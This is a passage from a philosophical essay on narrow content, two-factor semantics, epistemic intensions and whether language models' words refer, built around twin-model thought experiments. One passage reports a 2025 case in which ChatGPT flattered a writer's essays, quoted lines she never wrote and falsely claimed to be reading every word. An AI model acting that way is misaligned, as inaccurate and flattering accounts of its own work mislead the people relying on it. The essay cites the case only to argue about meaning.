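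If the twin models' contents do differ, the difference comes from who wrote their training texts and what those people were writing about, since the texts themselves are identical. Cappelen and Dever's main example, by contrast, is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that a bank has trained to give people credit scores. With other training data, the same program could have ended up assessing people's political affiliation, but its weights would then have been different too.

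As abstract structures, the twin models are the same thing, and one thing can't both be about water and not be about water. Any difference in content would have to belong to the two trained systems, each with its own history. If somebody mixed up the files that contain their weights, nobody could tell by inspecting the files which model had learned from people who drank H₂O.

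## Narrow content and two-factor theories

Because the twin models' weights are identical, inspecting the files can reveal only what the models have in common. Any content it reveals is therefore narrow content, which internal duplicates must share, rather than wide content, which can differ between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, philosophers disagree about whether narrow content exists and, if it does, what sort of content it is.

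The main argument for narrow content concerns behaviour. Block imagines that he and his Twin Earth duplicate are each beside a swimming pool when their trousers catch fire. Each man thinks "Water puts out fires" and jumps in. Only Block's thought is about H₂O, but the two jumps seem to have the same explanation. He also imagines a bus full of tourists, half from Earth and half from Twin Earth, with no relevant differences in their genes or past sensory stimulation. Only the Earthlings prefer drinking water to drinking petrol, because the others have no thoughts about water. A psychologist trying to explain this difference would have to attribute it to something that had made no difference to anyone's brain.

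According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, externalists such as Burge reply that local causes matter but that there is still good reason to distinguish the twins' contents by the things each has interacted with. They can add that a shared cause need not be a shared content. We can explain why the twin models give the same answers by pointing to their identical weights, without mentioning content. Defenders of narrow content therefore have to show that duplicates share a kind of content as well as machinery.

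### Role and reference as two factors

Hartry Field, Colin McGinn and Block divide content into two factors. The inner factor is a state's short-arm conceptual role, and the outer factor is its relation to things in the world. On McGinn's version, as Senor explains it, a content is an ordered pair:

content = ⟨R, C⟩

R is a truth condition, which a theory of reference supplies, and C is a conceptual role.

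Either factor can vary while the other stays the same. Block uses Superman as an example in *Functional Role Semantics*. Since Superman is Clark Kent, "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same truth condition. But Lois Lane doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent, so she accepts one sentence and rejects the other. The two sentences differ only in their roles. On Twin Earth, the roles are the same but the reference differs.

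| Pair | Role | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Lois's "Superman" and "Clark Kent" | Different | Same |
| The two Oscars' "water" | Same | Different |
| The twin models' "water" | Same | Different, if each model's training texts connect it with the local liquid |

The theory also answers an objection to theories that treat meaning as a procedure for handling symbols. Fodor joked that if the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" were an instruction to look for a sentence in a certain library book, the question wouldn't be about Napoleon. Block replies that the procedure is only the inner factor, and that the outer factor determines what the question is about. Likewise, a language model's procedures for "Napoleon" operate only on vectors and tokens, but it doesn't follow that the model's states are about them.

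### What holds the factors together

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor argued that nothing guarantees that the two factors give a thought the same truth condition. Oscar₂'s thought has the same role as Oscar₁'s thought that water is wet. If role determines a proposition, Oscar₂'s thought is true if and only if water is wet. But his causal relations make it true if and only if XYZ is wet. In principle, a thought's causes could even make it true if and only if dogs are animals, while its role makes it true if and only if grass is purple.

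Senor agrees that a theory with this result would be hopeless. If satisfying either condition made a thought true, a visitor from Earth who looked at XYZ and thought "That's water" would be right. If a thought had to satisfy both, a true thought about water could count as false. But he points out that neither Block nor McGinn holds that role supplies its own truth condition. Role determines how a thinker represents something, while reference determines what she represents, so the theory doesn't assign her thought two conflicting truth conditions.

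Fodor and Lepore can still ask why a given role goes with one kind of referent and not another. Block had offered an answer in 1986, that a word's role determines *how* it refers, although not what it refers to. Suppose the stories about Moses originated with an Egyptian fig merchant who made them up about himself. We would conclude that Moses never did what the Bible says, rather than that there was no Moses. If we had used names differently, we would have concluded that there was no Moses, and the description theory would have been true of names. For Block, our use of "Moses" in such reasoning makes a causal theory true of the name. That theory and the speaker's surroundings then determine whom she refers to.

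Block's answer explains why the factors aren't independent, but it assumes that an inner pattern of judgements can determine a single relation to the world. We think our judgement about the fig merchant favours a causal theory because we already assume that the judgement is about people and causes. Putnam's permutations would preserve the pattern of judgements while changing what they are about. Block's answer therefore needs something outside the conceptual role to rule out those permutations.

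The twin models would give the same answer about the fig merchant, since both assign the same probability to any given response. If their answer matched ours, that would be some evidence that their names have the role Block describes. The evidence would be weaker if their training texts included discussions of Kripke, because the models might only be reproducing what philosophers had written.

### A function from contexts

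Fodor tried another way of describing what the Oscars share. Oscar₁ refers to H₂O, but if he had grown up on Twin Earth he would have referred to XYZ. On this proposal, the narrow content of his concept is a function from contexts to wide contents:

N(Earth) = H₂O

N(Twin Earth) = XYZ

The word "I" works similarly. Everyone uses it by the same rule, which yields a different person for each speaker.

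The obvious objection is that such a function isn't about anything. Its value on Earth is about a liquid, but until we specify a context, a thought has nothing to be right or wrong about. Similarly, grasping the rule for "I" doesn't amount to thinking of anyone in particular. Chalmers notes in *The Components of Content* that Fodor raised this problem himself and later gave up narrow content because of it.

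Block also pointed out that to apply the function to a new context, we have to decide which features of the thought stay the same there. If we keep only the inner symbol's form, the symbol may mean steel in some contexts. If we keep its reference, it refers to H₂O in every context. We can't keep its narrow content, because that is what we are trying to define. Stephen White proposed a related account that requires a functional duplicate of the whole thinker in each context, but on that account any new belief changes all the thinker's narrow contents.

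For the twin models, it seems natural to keep the weights the same. But then every update gives a model new narrow contents, as strict holism implied. There could also be a third planet where "water" means steel, "drink" means weld, and so on through the vocabulary, and where people, by an astonishing coincidence, write exactly the same texts. A model trained there would have the same weights, so the function's value for that planet would be steel. Nothing unites H₂O, XYZ and steel except that each is what people on its planet call "water".

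### Worlds considered as actual

Chalmers wants narrow content to have its own truth conditions. He starts from two ways of thinking about a world with XYZ in its lakes. We can suppose that our own world is like this and that our chemists have been wrong, in which case water has turned out to be XYZ. Chalmers calls this considering the world as actual. Or we can accept that our lakes contain H₂O and ask what would have been true if they had contained XYZ. If Kripke and Putnam are right, XYZ would not have been water. This is considering the world as counterfactual.

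A world might contain both planets, so a thinker who supposes that it is actual also has to know where in it she is. Chalmers therefore uses centred worlds, or scenarios, each of which is a world with one individual and one time marked. A concept then has two intensions:

epistemic intension: scenario considered as actual → extension

subjunctive intension: world considered as counterfactual → extension

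A concept's extension is what it applies to. The rows of this table show which scenario is actual, and the columns show the world we go on to imagine:

| Actual scenario | "Water" in the H₂O world | "Water" in the XYZ world |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O in the lakes | H₂O | H₂O |
| XYZ in the lakes | XYZ | XYZ |

The diagonal, from H₂O at the top left to XYZ at the bottom right, is the epistemic intension. Both Oscars share it, so it is narrow. Oscar₁'s subjunctive intension is the top row and Oscar₂'s is the bottom row, so subjunctive intensions are wide.

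Whole thoughts have epistemic intensions too. A scenario verifies a thought if it would be irrational to accept that the scenario is actual and deny the thought. Suppose each Oscar thinks "There is water in my pool". A scenario with XYZ in both the lakes and the pool verifies both men's thoughts. A scenario with XYZ in the lakes but H₂O in the pool makes both false. Unlike Fodor's function, this content sets a condition that a thinker's surroundings can meet or fail to meet. It also avoids Block's question about what to keep the same, because the thought need not occur in the scenario. For example, "Someone is thinking" can be false of a scenario without thinkers.

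The account also explains how the inner and outer aspects of content are related. A concept refers to the value of its epistemic intension for the thinker's actual scenario, where the epistemic and subjunctive intensions always agree. For example, Lois's concepts of Superman and Clark Kent refer to the same man in her world, but they pick out different men in a scenario where the hero and the reporter are two people.

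Chalmers acknowledges that the account is too coarse for mathematics. "2 + 2 = 4" and "Pi is irrational" are true in every scenario, so they have the same epistemic intension although they are different thoughts. For machines, a more serious limitation is that the definition relies on what it would be *rational* to conclude. We can ask a model what water is if the lakes contain XYZ, but its answer shows what it is disposed to output, which may be a mistake. As Kripke showed, it is hard to identify mistakes without assuming what the thinker means. Chalmers says that nobody has yet explained epistemic content in purely natural terms, and he thinks it depends on both functional organisation and conscious experience. His account therefore defines narrow content but does not show that a language model has any.

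### One role that extends into the world

Harman rejects a separate inner factor. On his long-arm view, the twin models' states have different roles if their histories connect them with different liquids. To explain how Putnam can refer to elms without being able to recognise them, Harman even counts the role "elm" plays in experts' minds as part of its role for Putnam.

If such roles contain an ordinary theory of reference, as Block suspects, the two views may differ only verbally. Harman can accept that the twins share something internal while denying that it is a content. Fodor once accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", the mistake of assuming that something with meaning remains when you remove a content's relations to the world, as if subtracting colour from redness left colourless redness.

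Block prefers to compare the inner factor to the forward movement of an attacker's fist, which is real and worth studying even though it isn't by itself a hit. He is willing to call this factor a "determinant" of meaning instead of a kind of meaning. This concession matters for machines because, if short-arm role is only one determinant of content, showing that a language model has the right role doesn't yet show that its states are about anything.

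### Mirror Man

In *Narrow content* (2018), Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that every version of internalism is either false or "pointless", as Bourget and Mendelovici put it in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?* (2021). Part of their case is that the internalist has to keep adding to what a narrow content takes into account.

Suppose two internal duplicates live in the same world, one in Lisbon and one in Porto, and each thinks "I am in Lisbon". Only one is right, so a narrow content can't be a function from worlds alone to truth values. Marking a thinker in each world solves this problem. But someone whose inner life repeats itself exactly could have matching thoughts that are true on one occasion and false on another, so we also have to mark a time, which gives us Chalmers's scenarios.

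Mirror Man is perfectly symmetrical and has two matching thoughts at once, only one of which is true. For example, he thinks "That is hot" about a cup on his left and another on his right, but only the left cup is hot. If the thoughts match in every internal respect, they have the same narrow content, f. They also share the same world w, thinker m and time t, so f(w, m, t) would have to be both true and false.

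Language models make this case less exotic. Two users may send the same prompt at the same moment, and the model may compute identical activations for both. If it represents each user as living in Madrid, it may be right about one and wrong about the other. An internalist can avoid the contradiction of the same content being both true and false by treating each conversation as a separate thinker, but then she needs a reason for counting thinkers this way.

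She could instead mark the thought itself. Chalmers had suggested that a scenario's centre may need to include a marked experience or thought, for instance when someone sees two symmetrical red spots. This removes the contradiction, but it also makes narrow content too easy to find. We could assign every thought the same function, which takes a world and a marked thought and yields the thought's truth value in that world. Duplicates would always share this "content", but only because everyone would, and it would explain nothing about how anyone reasons or acts. The internalist therefore has to show that her chosen function explains something.

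Critics also reply that Mirror Man's thoughts are indexical, like thoughts about "here" or "that", so they don't refute narrow content for other thoughts. This reply helps Chalmers less, because his account of "water" also depends on what surrounds the individual at the centre. Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne’s Narrow Content*, calls the argument a "formidable stumbling-block" for future internalists. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, thinks that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne's framework doesn't suit the question, but that a more traditional one makes their case stronger. He adds that they don't address one appealing internalist picture.

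### Whatever these writers call "water"

If epistemic intensions survive these objections, we can ask which ones a text-trained model might have. Oscar₁'s concept of water picks out roughly the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes around him, which he knows by its look, taste and feel. A model that has processed only text can complete the sentence "Water is a clear…", but it has no perception of water's look or taste to connect with the words.

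On Chalmers's treatment of deference, someone who can't tell elms from beeches may have a concept that picks out, in each scenario, whatever the people around her call "elm". If a language model can defer in this way, its concept of water may pick out whatever the writers of its training texts call "water". This content is narrow because both twin models would have it, although it would pick out H₂O for one and XYZ for the other.

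The model also has plenty of descriptive knowledge, for example that water falls as rain, freezes at 0 °C and is good to drink. But it learned "rain", "freezes" and "drink" from the same texts. If it uses these words deferentially too, its descriptions connect "water" with more of the writers' words without connecting any of them with a look or a taste. We can see the difference from Oscar₁ by adding the third planet, this time with H₂O in its lakes:

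| Scenario considered as actual | Oscar₁'s "water" | The model's "water", if deferential |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O in the lakes, and writers call it "water" | H₂O | H₂O |
| XYZ in the lakes, and writers call it "water" | XYZ | XYZ |
| H₂O in the lakes, but writers call steel "water" and use their other words differently too | H₂O | Steel |

We can't settle the matter by asking the model, because we would have to ask in English, and the content of English words for the model is what we want to find out. Chalmers describes a method of Carnap's for finding the intension of "horse", in which we present a speaker with many possible cases, in words, pictures or films, and ask which of them are horses. If we described the third planet to a chatbot, it might well answer, as Oscar₁ would, that the liquid in the lakes is water and that people there use the word for something else. But that answer would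 depend on the content the model gives to the words in our description. Chalmers's definition allows only neutral words in the description of a scenario, which excludes most names, words for natural kinds and any words the thinker uses deferentially. For a text-trained model, this may leave little more than the vocabulary of logic and mathematics, and perhaps words such as "cause".

Even so, this vocabulary could support some thought. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), Chalmers argues that a being without any senses could think, for instance about mathematics, so a language model's lack of senses doesn't by itself prevent it from thinking. A text-trained model might therefore have the same narrow content as we do for "prime number", but much thinner content for "water". For "red", it might have only "the colour these writers call 'red'" and facts about how that colour relates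 to others.

A person can have the ordinary concept of water without having every sense. Block reports Fodor's point that he could share the concept with a blind version of himself. But the blind Fodor can still touch and drink water, so the example doesn't show that someone could have the same concept from text alone.

A camera could bring a model closer to having a concept like "the stuff that looks like this". On Chalmers's two-tier view, perceptual states could then supply the basic contents on which its other concepts build. On the third planet, such a model might pick out the liquid in the lakes even though the writers call steel "water". That would depend on whether the look or the word mattered more to how the model used the concept. Researchers could investigate this by giving a model pictures with captions that don't match them.

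The source of the pictures also matters. Oscar₁'s concept picks out the liquid around *him*, but a model trained on photographs from the internet isn't near any of the lakes in them. A robot with a camera has its own surroundings, so "the liquid around here" could pick out something definite for it. For a model in a data centre, the scenario might have to be centred on its training history.

A camera doesn't give a model taste or thirst, and it may not give it conscious experience. If "looks like this" requires only the ability to recognise water and use the result in reasoning, a vision-language model could have that content. Chalmers believes the content of at least some concepts requires conscious experience. If "looks like this" does, the camera may provide only "whatever produces pixel patterns of this kind". The twin models would have the same narrow contents in either case. XYZ looks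 just like water, so matching photographs from the two planets would contain the same pixels, and training on them would again produce identical weights.

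## Whether a language model's words refer

It is disputed whether the word "Peano" refers to Peano when a chatbot outputs "Peano was an Italian mathematician". This question concerns only the word on the screen, not the model's inner states or what the model itself might mean. Kripke distinguished what a speaker's word refers to from what the speaker has in mind. If Ana sees Smith in the distance, mistakes him for Brown and says "Brown is raking the leaves", she has Smith in mind, but her word refers to Brown. The dispute about chatbots is mainly about what the word refers to.

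### Putnam's ant and the machine that talks about apples

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagines an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw him. Putnam concludes that the trail doesn't depict or refer to Churchill, although a passer-by could use it as a picture of him. The same would be true if the ant had traced the letters of Churchill's name.

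Putnam then considers a machine that converses in writing well enough to pass for a person, but has no sense organs or limbs. It can chat about apples but couldn't recognise one. Seeing an apple can lead a person to say "That's an apple", and deciding to buy apples can lead her to a shop, whereas the machine only produces sentences in response to other sentences. Two such machines could keep conversing just as convincingly if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam allows that the machine has some causal connection with apples through the people who built it, but he thinks the connection is too weak for its words to refer to them, because the machine would talk about apples in the same way if there were none left.

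This test seems too strict for names. Peano died in 1932, and nobody who talks about him today can meet him or notice any change in him. Putnam could answer that people's talk about the dead depends on other words, such as "man" and "book", which perception connects with the world. Anyone who thinks a text-trained model's words refer has to explain how they refer without any such connection.

### One false sentence about Peano

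Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt Putnam's example. Some ants leave a trail that spells "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a text message with the same words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke knows of Peano only from an article consisting of just this sentence. The sentence is false, since Gödel proved the theorem, so Luke has no substantial true beliefs about Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. Yet Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. A causal chain connects Luke's word with Peano, just as one connects Ana's "Gödel" with Gödel.

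Now suppose that a language model's training text includes the same article, and that the model later outputs the same sentence:

1. A word can refer to Peano even if its user has never met him, knows nothing true about him and couldn't recognise him, as long as the user belongs to a community whose use of the word leads back to him.
2. The language model belongs to such a community.
3. Therefore, its word "Peano" refers to Peano.

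Mandelkern and Linzen are confident of the first premise but don't claim to have established the second. They support it by pointing out that chatbots use language and interact with people in fairly ordinary ways.

Their argument is compatible with Bender and Koller's claim that no learner could work out from text alone what words refer to. Luke can't work out what his word refers to either, and he doesn't need to for it to refer. If the argument works, the word "water" in the twin models' outputs refers to different liquids, because the writers of their training texts used it for different liquids.

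In reply to the worry about perception, Mandelkern and Linzen describe Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends the messages he forms in his mind. He eventually writes things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would say that he has joined our community and that he refers to Peano. If so, referring to something doesn't require perceptual contact with it. But Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and we naturally assume that he intends to use words as his correspondents do, so the case doesn't show that something without intentions could refer.

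### Whether borrowing a name takes an intention

On Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to keep its reference, which a person who names her tortoise Gödel doesn't do. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag takes this requirement to be essential to Kripke's theory. On this reading, a causal path from Peano to the word "Peano" isn't enough for the word to refer to him, and a system without intentions can't inherit the reference of any name.

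Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention must be modest. Luke wants to speak truly, so in one sense he intends to refer to whoever proved the theorem. That was Gödel, but the name Luke uses still refers to Peano. Luke also doesn't have to think about reference or communities, since small children use names successfully without doing so. At most, then, a speaker needs an implicit intention to use the word in line with its history. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model can have such an intention, but warn against expecting more of models than of children.

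In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states, and argues that a model can still inherit reference without any intention. He distinguishes first picking up a name from using it later. In his example, Martha first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist. When she later asks whether Obama is still alive, she needn't intend to use the name as the conspiracy theorist did. It is enough that she doesn't intend to use it differently, and a system with no intentions automatically meets this condition.

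Koch agrees that when a speaker picks up a name, something has to ensure continuity with earlier use. An intention does this in people, and he says training does it in a language model, because developers build the model to use words as its training texts do. He thinks Kripke could accept this, since Kripke's requirement was meant to exclude cases like the tortoise.

Koch's proposal explains why the intention might not be needed, but he overstates how firmly training keeps a model to earlier use. If Ana tells a chatbot that her tortoise is called Gödel, it will then output the name in sentences about the tortoise. Koch can say that Ana has started a new chain and that the chatbot has joined it for the length of the conversation. But then something other than training must determine which chain each "Gödel" in the output belongs to.

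Cappelen and Dever take a more radical approach in *Making AI Intelligible*. They think that philosophers built features peculiar to humans into theories of reference, and that we should remove these features before applying the theories to machines. One theory they revise is Gareth Evans's, on which a name refers to the main causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. Evans wanted to explain how a name's reference can change without anyone intending it. "Madagascar", for instance, once named part of the African mainland, but it now names the island because travellers who meant to use the name as others did applied it there. Evans took the information to be something the speaker believes. Cappelen and Dever replace these beliefs with information that a system receives in training, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) explain in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*.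 A model's word "Peano" could then refer to Peano because he is the main source of the information given under that name in the training texts.

This theory can give a different result from Kripke's. If every sentence about "Peano" in the training text described Gödel's work, the chain of uses would still lead back to Peano, but Gödel would arguably be the main source of the information. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so either the name has no main source or its main source is a famous boxer. In the second case, when a model tells some other Muhammad his credit score, it is talking about the boxer. The objection works if all the occurrences of a name in training together determine its source. A defender would have to let the source vary with the context in which the model outputs the name.

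### What a word's history explains

Ostertag also objects that a word's history can't fully explain its reference, even when people use the word. To explain why one thing is the case rather than another, we have to cite a difference between them. H₂O has a place in the history of our word "water" and XYZ doesn't, so history can explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. But every water molecule contains an oxygen atom, so people encountered oxygen whenever they encountered H₂O, and history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen.

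We could add that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who don't call pure oxygen "water". But chemists also ask for a glass of water without expecting it to be pure. In the laboratory, a chemist who wants a warm water bath means something less exact by the word than one studying isotopes. Ostertag doubts that anyone could explain, without mentioning our beliefs or intentions, how the rest of us defer to only the right uses.

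The objection defeats the view that bare causal chains determine reference, but it matters less for a model that borrows a word. The people who first used "water" presumably had the liquid in mind, not a component such as oxygen. That is also part of the word's history, so someone who picks up the word later doesn't have to exclude oxygen again. The remaining question is whether a model can borrow a reference that people have already fixed. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents this if models can have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deferring to other speakers, but he is unconvinced that either condition holds.

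In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy think the externalist account covers only a narrow class of words, such as names and words for natural kinds. The history of "democracy" or "love" doesn't lead back to an object that somebody could have pointed to. "Here" and "now" depend on the speaker's place and time, and it is hard to say where a language model is. They are internalists about meaning and agree with the philosopher P. F. Strawson that people use words to refer, but the words themselves don't refer. On their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same data, and we treat them differently because we suspect that Luke meant something.

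They also consider a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spelled out English sentences. They think its output would obviously have no philosophical significance, however accurate and fluent it was. An externalist can agree, since nobody used those marks to refer to anything. The example shows that fluent output isn't enough for reference, but a model trained on Wikipedia differs from the ant model because people used the words in its training text to refer to things.

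Baggio and Murphy recognise that denying reference creates a problem. If "Peano taught in Bologna" means nothing until someone interprets it, then only the reader's interpretation can be false, and it becomes hard to hold a chatbot's output to any standard. They suggest that a text can be *about* something without referring to it. A chatbot's summary of physics papers is about electrons because "electron" designates electrons in human language. This brings them close to Mandelkern and Linzen on names and scientific terms. Both sides would check the sentence about Bologna against the facts of Peano's life, but they disagree about whether the connection between the word and the man counts as reference.

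### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that chatbots' outputs have no meaning at all:

1. A sentence has a meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have such intentions and beliefs.
3. Therefore, their outputs are meaningless.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that what she said is false, although it would have been true on her listeners' interpretation. They conclude that her intention determined which meaning "bat" had. The point extends to words that aren't ambiguous within one variety of English, because speakers could have attached any meaning to any sound.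 "Boot" means footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also mean the luggage space of a car, and a speaker's intention helps determine which conventions she is following.

These intentions can be implicit. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that language models lack even implicit intentions. The program that splits text into tokens assigns "bat" the same number whether the text is about animals or cricket. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any intentions a model had would be intentions to predict tokens. Engineers also use the same network design for proteins and brain scans, and nothing in the vectors identifies them as representing language.

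The argument about "bat" doesn't account for attention, which adds information from the surrounding words to each occurrence after both start with the same vector. Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that language models distinguish fine-grained senses of a word in this way. The argument about training resembles what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, since its conclusion about what a system does is based on the criterion used to train it. These points don't show that language models have implicit intentions, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye haven't ruled out internal differences that could serve the same function.

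Against the externalist, they repeat Kripke's requirement and add that a general intention to speak as the community does wouldn't determine which "bat" a model means. To explain what implicit deference would involve, they describe someone who acquires a concept of Peano by reading about him and can combine it with her other concepts in new thoughts. If she later named an aardvark Peano, she would acquire a second concept, which would explain her use of the name for the animal. They think a model has no such concepts.

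Hattiangadi and Schoubye also answer the conceptual-role defence, on which a model means conjunction by "and" if it follows the rules for introducing and eliminating the word. They reply that these rules are only templates. An electrical circuit can follow the same pattern if its lamp lights only when both switches are on, but the lamp doesn't mean "and". The pattern amounts to conjunction only if sentences with content fill its blanks, and they have already argued that a model's sentences have none. A conceptual-role theorist would reject that argument, because on her view the sentences get their content from their own roles, at the same time as "and" does, and no lamp is part of a comparable network of inferences. The reply therefore depends on their main argument and doesn't independently refute the conceptual-role theory. Their objection is stronger if the theory is meant to explain reference,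 because internal roles alone don't determine what a model's other words refer to.

If outputs are meaningless, we need to explain how people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers pretend a competent speaker produced the text and interpret it accordingly, which gives it what they call ersatz meaning. When someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal", she takes "bat" to mean the animal because only that interpretation is relevant and informative, though on their view there is no fact about what the word means there.

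In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised them and quoted lines that she hadn't written. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." Stone and Stojnić use the exchange to argue that we can call this reply false only because its words have their ordinary meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that it was false only within the pretence, which is an odd consequence of their view.

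### Libraries and new names

Perhaps chatbots' words have meaning only because people's words do. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) explore the idea that a language model is more like a library than a librarian. A photocopier has no intentions, but a photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful because it preserves the meaning Rachel Carson gave her text. A language model seldom copies whole texts, but they think its output can still derive meaning from the training text, because the process that produces the output is sensitive to whether people can understand it.

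Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model is sensitive only to statistical patterns. They imagine that the training texts came from speakers of English\*, a language with the same sentences as English but very different meanings. As with the twin models, the weights and outputs would be the same. But speakers of English\* could understand those texts as well as we understand ours, so the case doesn't show that the model is insensitive to intelligibility. An externalist would add that the outputs mean different things in the two cases.

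New names are a harder problem for the comparison with a library. Stone and Stojnić retell a case in which Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a real historical figure and describe him. It called him "Marion Starlight" and wrote that he was born in the 18th century, attacked the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The obvious candidate is Robespierre. This suggests an argument that the model has intentions:

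1. "Marion Starlight" in this text refers to Robespierre.
2. Nobody had used the name for him before, so the model can't have inherited its reference.
3. If the model didn't inherit the reference, it must have intended to refer to Robespierre.
4. Therefore, the model had an intention.

Stone and Stojnić reject the third line. Suppose a friend plays the same game and writes the same description, but she has Paul Barras in mind and has confused his life with Robespierre's. They think her text is still about Robespierre, because the description fits him. If so, the facts determine whom the name refers to, and the writer's intention doesn't matter, whether the writer is a person or something without a mind.

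They may not be right about the friend. If she then said "I meant Barras", many people would conclude that "Marion Starlight" was her name for Barras and that she had told us false things about him. But there is another way to avoid the third line. Kripke allowed that a description can fix the reference of a new name, as it may have done for "Neptune". The user asked for a real person under an invented name, so the user and any later reader can treat "Marion Starlight" as the name of whoever fits the description. Even if a description can fix a name's reference only when someone intends it to, the user's intention might be enough.

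The intentions of a system's designers may also help determine what its words refer to. The "you" in a bank's form letter refers to whoever receives it because the programmers intended it to, even though they never met the recipient. Developers could likewise intend a chatbot's words to have their ordinary meanings. That general intention might connect "Peano" with Peano. But since no designer chooses the words of a particular output, it wouldn't determine which Muhammad a sentence is about, or whether "bat" means the animal.

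### Meaning without intention

Stone and Stojnić describe the whole dispute in terms of three claims that can't all be true:

- Chatbots' outputs are meaningful.
- Outputs are meaningful only if the chatbot has intentions to communicate.
- Chatbots have no such intentions.

Stone and Stojnić reject the second claim for people as well as chatbots. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "rats" by mistake. Her answer is false and she loses the point, although she intended neither the word nor its meaning. Psychologists explain such slips by supposing that a thought activates several related words in the speaker's memory and that this process sometimes selects the wrong one. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the word someone produces depends on which stored item the process selects and on the causal history that connects the item with earlier uses. They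 think language models also select words from what they have learned, though by a different mechanism, so the models' words have their ordinary meanings too.

Pronouns seem to be a difficulty, since philosophers usually explain what "she" refers to by what the speaker intends. Stone and Stojnić argue that linguistic rules determine this instead. They give the example "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Thatcher is the sensible reading of "her", but people report that the sentence sounds like a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". When two clauses are parallel, an object pronoun takes its reference from the object of the preceding clause. If the speaker's intention determined the reference, readers should easily take "her" to mean Thatcher.

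On this account, a chatbot's output only has to conform to the conventions of English. Similarly, a computer can make a move in chess without intending to follow the rules.

Slips of the tongue show that a speaker can produce a meaningful word without intending that word, but not that she could do so without any intentions. The quiz contestant still intends to answer in English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that this general intention makes "rats" an English word when she says it. To settle the matter, we would need a clear case in which something with no intentions produces a meaningful new sentence, but the two sides disagree about whether there are such cases.

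### What a referring word shows about thought

| | Do the words refer? | Does the system need an intention? | Does it have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Plausibly | At most an implicit one | Open |
| Koch | Yes, for names and many other terms | No, training can replace it | Assumes not |
| Cappelen and Dever (2021) | Yes, at least sometimes | No | Not needed |
| Ostertag | Doubtful | Yes, on Kripke's account | Doubtful |
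| Baggio and Murphy | No, though texts can be about things | Yes | No |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No | Yes | No |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Yes | Perhaps for new names | Perhaps |
| Stone and Stojnić | Yes | No | Probably not |

The parties in the table disagree much more about whether reference requires an intention than about whether present models have one. Cappelen and Dever have since become an exception. According to Stone and Stojnić, they argued in 2025 that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with its own beliefs and desires.

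If the words do refer, chatbots' outputs can be true or false without any pretence, so we can say that ChatGPT gave Guinzburg a false answer. It doesn't follow that ChatGPT was thinking about her essays. Stone and Stojnić imagine three bots that produce the same conversation. Human workers secretly write the first bot's replies, the second bot is a simple program that stitches together existing texts, and the third uses a neural network. On their account, the words mean the same in all three cases, although only the first bot's replies come from someone who clearly has thoughts. We therefore can't tell from the meaning of the words whether a thought lies behind them.

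A philosopher who thinks that reference requires an intention can't use a system's word as independent evidence that the system thinks, because she would have to know about the intention before she could be sure that the word refers. New names looked like an exception, because "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre whatever we assume about GPT-4's mind. But they are not an exception if the description or the user's request is enough to fix the name's reference.

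If a language model's words didn't refer to anything, that wouldn't show that the model has no thoughts. If Ana invents a word and writes it on a wall without giving it a meaning, the word doesn't refer to anything, but she may be thinking about Peano as she writes it.

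## What a model's inner states represent

A chatbot's words may refer to things even if none of the states that produce them is about anything, so it takes a separate argument to show that those states represent something. One possible example is a pattern of activations that researchers at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appears when the model processes the bridge's name in English or several other languages, or a photograph of the bridge. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

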